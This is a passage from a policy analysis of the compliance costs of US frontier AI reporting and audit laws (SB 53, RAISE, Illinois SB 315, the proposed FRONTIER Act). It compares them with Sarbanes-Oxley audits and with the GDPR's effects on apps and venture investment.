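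The cost could grow even if every state copied the same text. As a rough calculation, suppose all 50 states required a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. A developer would file 200 a year instead of the 12 it will owe three states. At two hours per filing and $200 an hour, that would cost $80,000. If each state also set up its own office and charged each developer $250,000 a year for it, the fees would come to $12.5 million a year. New York and Illinois will set up offices and charge developers for them, but the $250,000 is only a guess based on California's budget forecast. The fees would be about 0.02% of Anthropic's revenue, but 2.5% for a developer whose revenue had just passed $500 million.

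Three such laws are cheap to follow together, but 50 might not be, because companies would be paying for 50 offices to read the same documents.

People can also object to a patchwork of state laws even if compliance is cheap, because one state can end up setting the rules for companies in another. If every developer follows the strictest state, then Illinois decides whether a company in Texas has an auditor.

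### Attempts to block state laws

Congress came close to stopping state AI laws in 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of the president's priorities, included a ten-year moratorium on them until the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it.

Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order on December 11, 2025. According to CSIS, the order created a task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would displace state laws. Crowell & Moring says it is unclear whether such a standard would survive a legal challenge unless Congress had given the commission the power to issue it.

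According to Dunne, the order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to repeal or narrow some legislation, but it didn't stop the frontier laws. New York amended RAISE three months later, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following summer. A company that had waited for the federal government to remove its obligations would have lost time it needed to prepare.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

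On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the more serious federal proposal, the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal research organization, says Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat willing to support a bill that displaced state laws.

Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Large frontier developers would have to write plans for handling risks before they release new models, and report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft also includes whistleblower protections and independent verification organizations, outside bodies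 that would assess developers.

A three-year limit on preemption would reduce the savings. If preemption began in 2027 and Congress didn't renew it, the state laws could apply again in 2030. A cautious developer would keep its state templates and track changes in the state laws, so it would avoid the fees and filings but still pay for some legal work.

The sponsors turned the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent it to two committees the same day. As of early December 2026, neither chamber appears to have passed it, and the broader Great American AI Act appears to remain a discussion draft. Bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act.

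Obernolte's office says the bill creates a national standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations." The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. Despite the word "new," the clause appears to cover existing laws too, because the summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of statute it targets. States would keep their general laws, such as those against deceptive business practices.

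The federal rules that would take their place are stricter in most respects:

| | Three state laws | FRONTIER Act, as summarized |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with most of the duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years |
| Recipients of incident reports | Four state offices | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, plus any state attorney general who opts in |
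| Content of the framework | Ten subjects; the developer sets its own thresholds | Must also meet federal minimum requirements |
| Theft of weights that hurts nobody | No report | Report |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 | Yearly audit; continuing assessment as well for the very largest developers |
| Maximum civil fine for reporting failures | $1 million to $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |

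For a developer like Anthropic, the bill would remove some duplicate work. The company would have one main regulator and one set of definitions, and it would presumably stop paying New York's and Illinois's fees. But it would also have to meet federal minimum standards, report more incidents, and give an independent organization access to its unredacted records at any time. Each day of a failure would carry its own fine, whereas SB 53 is unclear about whether fines apply per day. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that none of the three states has.

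A young company could see a bigger change. Suppose a laboratory has spent $1.2 billion on AI development and earned $60 million. Under the state laws, it must produce only basic transparency reports and incident reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would need a framework and a yearly audit. A company with $600 million in revenue and $700 million in development spending would instead go from the full set of state duties to the basic federal ones.

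The FRONTIER Act would therefore replace the state paperwork but probably increase the total paperwork for the largest developers. Some might still prefer it, because one demanding regulator can be easier to plan for than three mild ones and an unknown number of future ones. Dunne expects the American approach to be heavier than Europe's in one respect, because the draft requires outside assessment, while the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems often accept a manufacturer's own declaration. However, the EU Code already requires outside evaluation of many frontier models.

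Congress can't remove the overlap with European law. A developer that sells in Europe would still have to write a separate Model Report, test for manipulation and report thefts within five days, whichever American law it followed.

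## Compulsory audits and the record of Sarbanes-Oxley

In California and New York, large developers report on their own conduct, and nobody checks the reports unless a watchdog complains or the attorney general investigates. From 2028, Illinois will require the same companies to pay an outside auditor to check their reports every year. A client note from the law firm Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes this as part of a broader shift from transparency to verification.

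The auditor's invoice is only part of the price:

yearly cost of an audit = auditor's fee + staff time spent answering the auditor + cost of keeping evidence + cost of fixing what the auditor finds

Suppose a company promises in its framework that a senior executive will approve the risk assessment for each frontier model before it goes on sale. The company releases four models in a year, and the executive approves two in writing and two in meetings where nobody took notes. The company has kept its promise, but the auditor asks for four dated approvals and gets two. Staff must then find people who remember the meetings, and the following year the company sets up a system to record every approval.

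If the executive had never looked at two of the assessments, the company would also have to start doing what it had promised. That expense comes from the safety commitment, and the audit only reveals it.

### What Illinois requires

The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Under the engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

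The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied," explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority, and disclose its own methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report. The developer publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. It keeps the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

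Bad findings therefore go to the official who can seek a fine, and the redaction rules don't let a developer remove a finding just because it is embarrassing.

Latham & Watkins lists what an auditor might look for under internal controls: a chief AI safety officer or equivalent, board oversight of catastrophic risk, written procedures for escalating incidents, regular internal reviews, and a set process for changing the framework. A company that already works this way mainly has to document it, while one that doesn't might have to create new jobs and pay for them every year.

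The first unsettled question is what the auditor has to check. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the checks "safety audits" and says they cover the act's framework requirements, as does Wilson Sonsini. Latham & Watkins says they cover compliance with the act. The engrossed text refers to "the requirements of this Section," which also contains the duties to publish transparency reports, submit internal-use summaries and avoid misleading statements, but not the duty to report incidents. An auditor can check the framework against company records fairly easily, but confirming that a company has said nothing misleading about catastrophic risk could, on a literal reading, mean going through a year of blog posts and interviews.

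The auditing standard is also unclear. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," a phrase from accountancy. Accounting standards cover how to gather evidence and stay independent, but not how to judge whether a developer's test for biological risk followed its framework. At a committee hearing in May 2026, the technology industry group TechNet objected that Illinois would be asking private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications.

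The deadline for the first audit is also unclear, because the audit and framework duties start on the same day and the engrossed text does not say when the auditor must finish. A developer might be able to hire its first auditor late in 2028 and receive the report in 2029. Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit requirement may make the Illinois act more vulnerable to a federal challenge than other states' AI safety laws.

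No developer has yet gone through an Illinois audit, so the best evidence on cost comes from a much older audit law.

### Section 404 and the $75 million line

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404 covers internal controls over financial reporting, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. For example, a company might have a rule that the employee who approves a payment can't also record it. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year and report on them. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to attest to that assessment by testing the controls and giving an opinion on them.

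Companies with at least $75 million in public float, the value of the shares that outside investors hold, have needed the auditor's opinion since 2004. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, repeatedly postponed the requirement for smaller companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

The line gave economists a natural experiment. A company with $74 million in public float is much like one with $76 million, but only the larger one had to comply at first. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this difference, and a similar one among foreign companies at $700 million, to separate the law's effects from other changes that affected companies after Enron. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, which was an aim of the law, but compliance was costly and on balance reduced the market value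 of small companies. Their investors apparently thought the costs outweighed the benefits.

The comparison is less reliable if companies deliberately stayed below the threshold, and they had a reason to. A company with $70 million in public float will probably cross it if it sells $10 million in new shares to outside investors, but won't if it borrows the money instead. According to a 2016 analysis on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the threshold made exempt companies more likely to borrow and less likely to sell new shares. Companies that borrow can still grow, so some of the avoidance may have changed how companies paid for expansion rather than how much they expanded. Borrowing instead of selling shares wouldn't help an AI developer stay below the threshold in Illinois, which depends on revenue.

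### What attestation costs

Section 404 costs large companies more in dollars but small companies more relative to their size. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 96 companies' audit fees from 2019 to 2023 and found that companies subject to attestation had costs 19% higher than exempt ones. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces older GAO figures in which audit fees were 0.56% of revenue at companies worth $75 million to $250 million and 0.13% at companies worth more than $1 billion.

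GAO also followed companies that lost their exemption from attestation. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it, and generally leveled off at the higher amount the next year. GAO warns that its sample doesn't represent all public companies.

Audit fees leave out the staff time, and the early costs of Section 404 were higher than people had expected. In 2007, regulators tried to reduce them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created to oversee auditors, replaced its 2004 standard for auditing internal controls with one that dropped procedures it considered unnecessary. The SEC issued guidance for managers at about the same time. Staff at the SEC (2009) then surveyed financial executives, and companies subject to attestation reported these costs:

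| | Before the 2007 reforms | After | Expected for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, mean | $2.87 million | $2.33 million | $2.03 million |
| Total cost, median | $1.19 million | $1.04 million | $905,000 |
| Audit fee for internal controls, median | $358,000 | $311,000 | $275,000 |
| Outside vendors, median | $100,000 | $90,000 | $55,000 |

The mean total compliance cost fell by 19% after the reforms. The reforms may not explain all of the drop, because companies also get better at compliance with practice, and the SEC's staff found that more experienced companies had lower costs relative to their assets. But companies in their second year of attestation paid significantly less after the reforms than equally experienced companies had before, which suggests that the clearer rules helped. The average cost didn't fall significantly for companies complying for the first time or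 for the smallest companies.

The survey also found that, after the reforms, the mean audit fee for internal controls was $652,000, only 28% of the mean total compliance cost. Employees' time was the largest item and could exceed half of the total. Some of that time went into the managers' own assessment, which Section 404(a) would have required even without an auditor.

### Benefits and effects on innovation

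In the SEC survey, 73% of respondents said Section 404 had improved their company's internal controls, and 48% said it had made the company better at preventing and detecting fraud. Most saw no effect on the company's value or its ability to raise capital. Most of those who answered an optional section thought the costs outweighed the benefits, although executives at larger companies were more favorable.

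Much of the benefit goes to people outside the company, so executives are not the best judges of the total. The SEC's staff also interviewed 30 lenders, analysts and other users of company accounts, who generally said that compliance had increased their confidence in those accounts. Studies of stock returns conflict. RAND describes one in which the companies least affected by Sarbanes-Oxley had higher returns, and another in which the most affected companies did.

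Exempting small companies from auditor attestation also has drawbacks. GAO looked at 100 cases from 2022 and 2023 in which companies had to correct published accounts. Among exempt companies, 73% cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of companies subject to attestation. The exemption may not explain the difference, since exempt companies are usually smaller and might have weaker controls even with an auditor's attestation. Whitehouse (2017) reported on a study that compared the savings from the exemption with its costs and suggested that investors were no better off for it.

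Officials have nevertheless widened the exemption several times to help young companies. Since 2012, newly public companies below a revenue limit, now $1.235 billion, have been able to skip attestation for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC exempted many companies with less than $100 million in revenue, partly to help biotechnology firms that spend years developing a product before they sell anything. GAO found research suggesting that exempt companies can put the time and money they save into growth and development. This is a reason to expect that attestation reduces innovation somewhat, but it doesn't show by how much.

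Exempting smaller companies may also fail to prevent some of the harm. In written testimony to a House subcommittee, Allen (2025) described research showing that financial regulation has important indirect costs that may arise regardless of company size. For a frontier developer, an indirect cost could be the weeks that safety researchers spend documenting last year's tests instead of designing better ones.

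The argument was still going on more than 20 years after the law passed. In 2025, Representative Ann Wagner asked whether the most burdensome provisions were "merely discouraging companies from ever going public in the first place" (Ho, *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*).

### How far the comparison holds

| | Sarbanes-Oxley, Section 404 | Illinois SB 315 |
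|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Thousands | A handful |
| What the auditor checks | Controls over financial reporting | Compliance with published safety commitments and related duties |
| Detailed standard | PCAOB standard from 2004, revised in 2007 | None written for frontier AI |
| Who could do the work at the start | Established accounting firms | A small and new profession |
| Who inspects the auditors | PCAOB | Nobody named in the audit provision |

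Sarbanes-Oxley and the Illinois law both require an outsider to test whether a company does what it says, so companies under either law need dated records and named people in charge. The Illinois standard also starts out vague, as Section 404's did for managers, who had no detailed SEC guidance until 2007. An auditor who doesn't know how much checking is enough has good reason to do too much, because missing a problem is worse for the auditor than charging for extra hours. So the first Illinois audits will probably be the most expensive, and costs should fall once auditors agree on a method.

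The cost of AI audits may fall more slowly than the cost of accounting audits did under Sarbanes-Oxley. Thousands of companies complied with Section 404 every year, so accounting firms learned quickly and could spread the cost of training over many clients. A firm that audits two frontier developers has only two audits a year to learn from and two clients to share its training costs.

After the reforms, Section 404 cost the average surveyed company $2.33 million, or about $3.5 million adjusted for inflation. If an Illinois audit cost the same, it would take 0.7% of revenue for a developer with just over $500 million and 0.005% for Anthropic. It would also cost about six times as much as a developer's yearly staff time for reporting duties, which is $562,000 by the highest estimate. The true cost of an audit is probably lower, because Section 404 covers controls over all of a large company's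 accounts, while a framework covers ten subjects. Still, an audit could easily cost more than producing all the documents it checks.

### The supply of auditors

Few organizations can do this work. Latham & Watkins notes that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the independence the act requires. It suggests developers consider firms from related fields, such as cybersecurity auditing, which could build the expertise before 2028.

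The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* warns that even rich developers "may struggle with scarce audit capacity and long lead times, slowing deployment." This objection was to the superseded version of New York's RAISE Act, so it now applies better to Illinois. It applies only in part, because Illinois doesn't tie audits to releases, and a developer can keep launching products while it waits for an auditor. A shortage would instead let auditors charge more. It could also leave a developer in breach, because the audit provision makes no exception for a company that can't find a qualified auditor.

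Having so few clients makes a shortage of auditors hard to fix. If ten developers each paid $500,000 a year, the market would be worth $5 million, enough to employ about 12 specialists at $400,000 each. A firm with only two or three such clients would also find it hard to criticize one, since the developer chooses its auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but that ban doesn't remove this pressure.

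In reply, the bill's supporters have mainly defended outside checks in general and stressed how limited this one is. Representative Daniel Didech, its House sponsor, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, where governments built safeguards so that people could trust the technology. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) also quotes Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, who said the auditor asks only "are you complying with your safety framework?" Wisor acknowledged that a company could pass and still release something risky.

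This partly answers both objections. An auditor who couldn't design a test for biological weapons risk can still check that the company ran the test it promised, on the date it claimed. That takes less judgment than TechNet feared, and fewer rare experts. But the auditor will still need some technical knowledge when a commitment is vague or a company substitutes one test for another.

California is trying to build the AI auditing profession that Illinois will need. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It creates a voluntary system of independent verification organizations, with requirements for their expertise, methods and independence, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. An earlier version would have set up a state commission to write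 standards for AI auditors, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with its own standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. That month, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators, according to Johnson's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

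Illinois's auditors could use California's standards as evidence of best practice, although Illinois doesn't have to accept them. The standards would help most if they were ready before the first audits in 2028.

### Evaluators inside the company

On December 7, 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which goes well beyond checking documents. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. This would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Developers would also have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them, and the state could issue emergency orders.

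If the state assigned the evaluators, a developer could not choose a lenient one. Mowshowitz (2026), whose commentary *RTFB* supports the bill, adds that it would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations. The draft Great American AI Act could conflict with some of California's new proposals, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If AB 1 passes, much of its cost will come from the required assessments and the state's power to intervene, so its total cost would be of little use in estimating the cost of a reporting duty alone.

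## Entry and investment: what European rules did and did not show

If someone decides not to start a company because of a law, no company's accounts record the loss. Critics argue that such losses could outweigh all the hours and fees that compliance requires, and they usually cite Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as evidence.

The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. It covers nearly every organization that handles personal data about people in the EU. Some of its duties are paperwork. Companies must assess the risks of their data processing, keep records of people's consent and notify the regulator of a data breach within 72 hours, according to the economist Garrett Johnson's *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023). Other duties limit what a company may do with data. The company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal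 data. It may collect no more than it needs, must delete data on request and can't freely send data outside Europe. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 has rough counterparts to the paperwork but not to the limits:

| GDPR duty | Type | Nearest duty in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of processing data | Paperwork, plus the assessment | Summarize assessments of catastrophic risk |
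| Keep records of consent | Paperwork | Keep unredacted documents for five years |
| Report a data breach within 72 hours | Paperwork | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days |
| Have a legal basis for using data | Limit on data | None |
| Collect no more data than necessary | Limit on data | None |
| Delete data on request | Limit on data | None |
| Restrict transfers outside Europe | Limit on data | None |

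Both kinds of duty can stop a new product. A developer will launch one only if

expected revenue − revenue lost to limits on data > development cost + cost of paperwork

Suppose an app would cost €2,500 to build and earn €3,000 from targeted advertising. If paperwork adds €600 to the cost, the developer drops the app. If the law instead makes targeted advertising harder and revenue falls by €600, the developer also drops it. Either way, the number of launches falls by one, but only the first case is evidence about reporting duties.

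### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports the most dramatic numbers. It covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and about a third fewer a year later. After GDPR took effect, developers launched 47% fewer apps per quarter.

The apps that disappeared together had only about 3% of the market, so few users would have missed them. The fall in launches could matter more, because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed. Launches of apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as launches in general. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated that users would eventually lose about 32% of the benefit they got from apps if developers can't predict success at all, and 17.5% if they have a little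 foresight.

The study by Janßen and colleagues lacks a good comparison group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared. For developers in six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues attribute the similar shares to the law's coverage of foreign companies that serve Europeans. But the shares would also be similar if something other than the GDPR had removed apps worldwide.

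The Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns (2022) proposed such a cause in *Response*. In December 2017, Google announced that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and it then removed outdated ones from its store. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in late March 2018, nearly two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no comparable drop.

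Janßen and colleagues reply that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain why the apps disappeared, but they discuss only a crackdown on apps without privacy policies and a slower review process, not the removal of outdated apps. They also found that the apps that disappeared had received fewer updates than those that stayed. They interpret this as a sign that developers didn't want to pay for compliance, but removing outdated apps would produce the same pattern.

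The fall in launches is stronger evidence of an effect, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. But the decline on both platforms began before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the app market may have been maturing.

The evidence is mixed on whether paperwork or limits on data caused the harm. Among apps that asked for sensitive information, such as a user's location, 29.7% disappeared within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of other apps. This suggests that the limits on data mattered. But even apps that did not ask for such information disappeared at roughly four times the store's usual rate.

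Janßen and colleagues also surveyed about 650 German app developers in 2019. About 86% named administrative burdens as a challenge of the GDPR, although 62% said they collected no personally identifiable information. About 9% had decided not to launch an app they had already prepared. Critics can fairly cite these answers as evidence that paperwork discourages very small producers.

However, the developers in the survey were very different from Anthropic or Google. About 39% were hobbyists, fewer than half earned any revenue from apps, and the median developer had published two apps. An afternoon of legal reading is a good reason to abandon an app that earns nothing. A company that spent $140 million training a model would drop it over $562,000 of paperwork only if it expected the model to make almost no profit.

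### Venture investment

Start-ups that raise venture capital are a closer match to frontier developers, some of which began that way. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared technology investments in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from INFORMS, the association that published the study.

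The 26% fall is relative to the American trend, so it could occur even if the number of European deals stayed the same. If Europe had 100 deals a month before and after the GDPR while the American number rose from 100 to 135, Europe would end up 26% behind. The economists' method assumes that, without the GDPR, European deals would have followed the American trend.

The comparison could also count the same loss twice. Suppose both regions start with 100 deals and investors move ten from Europe to America. Europe then has 90 and America 110, so Europe has 18% fewer deals than America although it lost only 10%. Johnson notes that Jia, Jin and Wagman acknowledge their method would overstate the effect if money moved abroad in this way. They got similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world excluding the United States, which makes a purely American cause less likely.

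The fall was 31% for companies that depended heavily on data, compared with an average of 26.1%, and it was larger for companies selling to consumers than for those selling to businesses. Both differences point to the limits on data more than to the paperwork. But 31% isn't far above the average, so the limits probably don't explain the whole fall. Paperwork could account for some of the rest, as could any other problem that affected European start-ups in 2018.

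Uncertainty may be the most important explanation. A follow-up study by Jia, Jin and colleagues, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), points out that investors couldn't tell which products complied with the GDPR because courts had not yet tested its terms. Start-ups that relied on large platforms also had to wait for the platforms to announce their own plans, and many platforms did so only around the enforcement date.

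The follow-up is about which investors withdrew. In its June 2025 version, EU deals led by American investors fell by an estimated 20.6% in number and 13.2% in value, relative to deals in the United States. The declines in deals by EU investors were smaller and not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join deals alongside European investors, who presumably understood the local law better.

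ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, cited the study as evidence of a 13% reduction in American venture investment in the EU. The revised version, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), makes a narrower comparison between industries that use a lot of personal data and industries that use less, in both Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. This removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy. In the European industries most exposed to the law, it found a 19.2% relative fall in funding rounds that included American investors but no European ones. This is good evidence that the GDPR changed who invested in data-heavy companies, but it doesn't estimate how much total investment Europe lost.

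Investors in frontier developers face less of this uncertainty. Someone who bought shares in a European advertising start-up in 2018 had to worry that its whole business might be illegal. Under SB 53, an investor might worry about a fine for a badly worded framework, but the law doesn't stop the company from training or selling its model. American investors in American developers also don't have to learn a foreign legal system.

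### Data storage and the cost of data

Established companies responded to the GDPR by using less data. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from Microsoft's cloud computing service to compare EU companies with similar American ones. EU companies cut data storage by 26% and data processing by 15% relative to the American companies. Economists would expect this response if the cost of data had risen by 22%.

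A 22% increase sounds alarming, but its effect on a company's total costs depends on how much of its spending goes on data:

rise in total cost ≈ data's share of total cost × rise in the cost of data

If data makes up 2% of a company's costs, a 22% increase in data costs raises the total by about 0.44%. Demirer and colleagues estimate that production costs rose by 0.1% to 0.6%. People can therefore accurately quote either 22% or 0.1% from the same study, depending on whether they mean data costs or production costs.

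The 26% fall in storage may not be a loss either, because the GDPR bars companies from keeping data they don't need. Some of the deleted data might have led to a useful product, but some probably only put the people it described at risk.

Record-keeping could have caused part of the 22% increase. In a presentation of the study, Jiménez Hernández lists it among the expenses, together with data security, customers' requests to delete their data, and large penalties for breaches. The study's estimate combines all of these, so it doesn't isolate the cost of record-keeping.

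Most companies in the study also used data differently from a frontier developer, which needs enormous amounts of it to train a model. A law that raised the cost of training data by 22% might hurt a frontier developer more than the average company. SB 53 and the other reporting laws do not restrict training data, so they wouldn't cause that harm.

Other studies that Johnson reviews suggest that data-heavy businesses suffered most. One study of nearly 267,000 European and American companies found no statistically significant effect on profit margins overall, but a 1.9% reduction in European industries that depend on data, such as banking and communications. If ordinary paperwork had been the main problem, margins should have fallen more widely. A British study found 12% fewer new companies and 13% more closures in the industries the privacy regulator watched most closely. That result could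 reflect either kind of duty, as well as fear of the regulator.

Johnson describes the evidence on innovation as more mixed than the evidence on companies' performance and competition. Many companies didn't comply fully. In surveys, most said they weren't ready when enforcement began, and websites that had dropped outside advertising and tracking services in May 2018 were using as many as before within a few months. The measured effects therefore reflect partial compliance, and full compliance might have cost companies more.

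### The €400,000 and 17% figures

Two other European figures appear to deal with AI directly. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) says that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some AI "systems and models" and raise development costs by up to 17%. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) repeats both figures and credits the 17% to work published in 2021 by Moritz Laurer and colleagues.

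The AI Act proposed in 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The estimates were for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Makers of these systems have to meet requirements on training data, logs, human oversight and accuracy, and much of that work is engineering rather than reporting.

The 17% figure is the cost of meeting those requirements as a share of the cost of developing the system. Laurer and co-authors clarified later in 2021, after others had applied the figure to AI investment in general, that it applied only to high-risk systems and to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. A company that already did half of that work would face an incremental cost of about 8.5%.

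Two papers that repeat the 17% figure also disagree about what it is a percentage of. Yew and colleagues describe it as an addition to development costs, so a €100 project would cost €117. Marino and Lane describe it as a share of the system's total expense, which would mean that compliance adds more than 20% to the other costs. Bill Marino co-wrote both papers, so even careful readers can confuse the two measures.

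Most of the €400,000 is probably the cost of a quality management system, the set of procedures a company uses to check its own products. The European Commission's 2021 assessment of high-risk AI, which The Future Society later borrowed from, put that cost at up to about €330,000. A company sets up the system once and can use it for many products, so multiplying €400,000 by the number of products would greatly overstate the total cost.

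The 17% and €400,000 figures give very different compliance costs for a frontier model. The Future Society assumed an investment of €1.99 billion. At 17% of that, compliance would cost about €339 million, some 240 times the group's own estimate, while €400,000 would be 0.02% of the investment. The two figures match only for a project that costs about €2.4 million, which is far too small to produce a frontier model.

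Neither figure is a sensible estimate for the EU Code's reports on frontier models, let alone for the three American laws. Both figures may still be useful to a small company that sells hiring software in Europe and must follow the high-risk rules.

### Moving away from the AI laws

A developer gains little by leaving a jurisdiction if it keeps selling there. The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU that sell their AI there, as the GDPR does for data. A laboratory that moved from Paris to San Francisco would still have to comply to sell its model in France. Similarly, a developer that moved from California to Texas would probably still have to file reports with California if it kept selling there.

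A company could leave the market instead, or change its product so that the law no longer covers it. Yew and colleagues examined many such strategies for the AI Act, including misuse of its exemptions for open-source software and scientific research. They found little documentation of companies using them by 2025, but noted that the law was new and companies were still working out their response.

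Measuring an effect on investment also requires the right starting date. Deals with European consumer start-ups had already fallen significantly between the GDPR's passage in 2016 and its enforcement in 2018. Investors in frontier developers likewise knew SB 53's requirements months before it took effect on January 1, 2026, so a comparison that starts on that date could miss money they had already moved.

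### Investment in American developers since SB 53

Investors continued to back the leading American developers after California passed its law. In November 2025, less than two months after the signing, Microsoft and Nvidia said they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic.

Even if the audit were as expensive as those under Sarbanes-Oxley, the reporting duties would cost about $4 million a year, or 0.03% of $15 billion. An investor who expected Anthropic to succeed would have little reason to change plans because of that cost.

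But rising investment doesn't prove that the law was harmless, because investment might have risen more without it. Suppose investors put $100 billion into frontier AI one year and $190 billion the next, with SB 53 in force, but would have put in $200 billion that second year without the law. Investment would have risen by 90% even though the law reduced it by $10 billion. Enthusiasm for AI has been so strong that it could hide a loss of that size.

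Total investment is also a poor measure of how small companies are affected. If SB 53 discouraged five founders who would each have raised $200 million, the industry would lose $1 billion and perhaps five new approaches to building AI. One large investment in an established company could replace that money, so the total might not fall. Similarly, the European accounting rules that Breuer and colleagues studied reduced the number of innovating companies but not an industry's total spending.

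Economists could try to copy the revised study of the GDPR by comparing companies that plan to train frontier models with other AI companies, before and after SB 53. But few companies train frontier models, so one unusual deal would change the average far more than it would among thousands of start-ups. With ten developers, a single investment of $15 billion could decide the result even if it had nothing to do with the law.

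A fall in investment would be just as hard to interpret. Higher interest rates, a shortage of chips or disappointing products could each cause one, so critics would be wrong to blame SB 53 without ruling out these other causes.

The more plausible danger is that investors see reporting laws as the first step toward stricter ones. If a company of Anthropic's size faced a 10% chance of a rule that delayed each launch by two weeks, its expected loss would be about $26 million in revenue per launch, or 46 times the highest estimate of what a year's paperwork costs. It is unclear whether reporting laws make such a rule more likely, since legislators could also decide from the published information that they don't need one.
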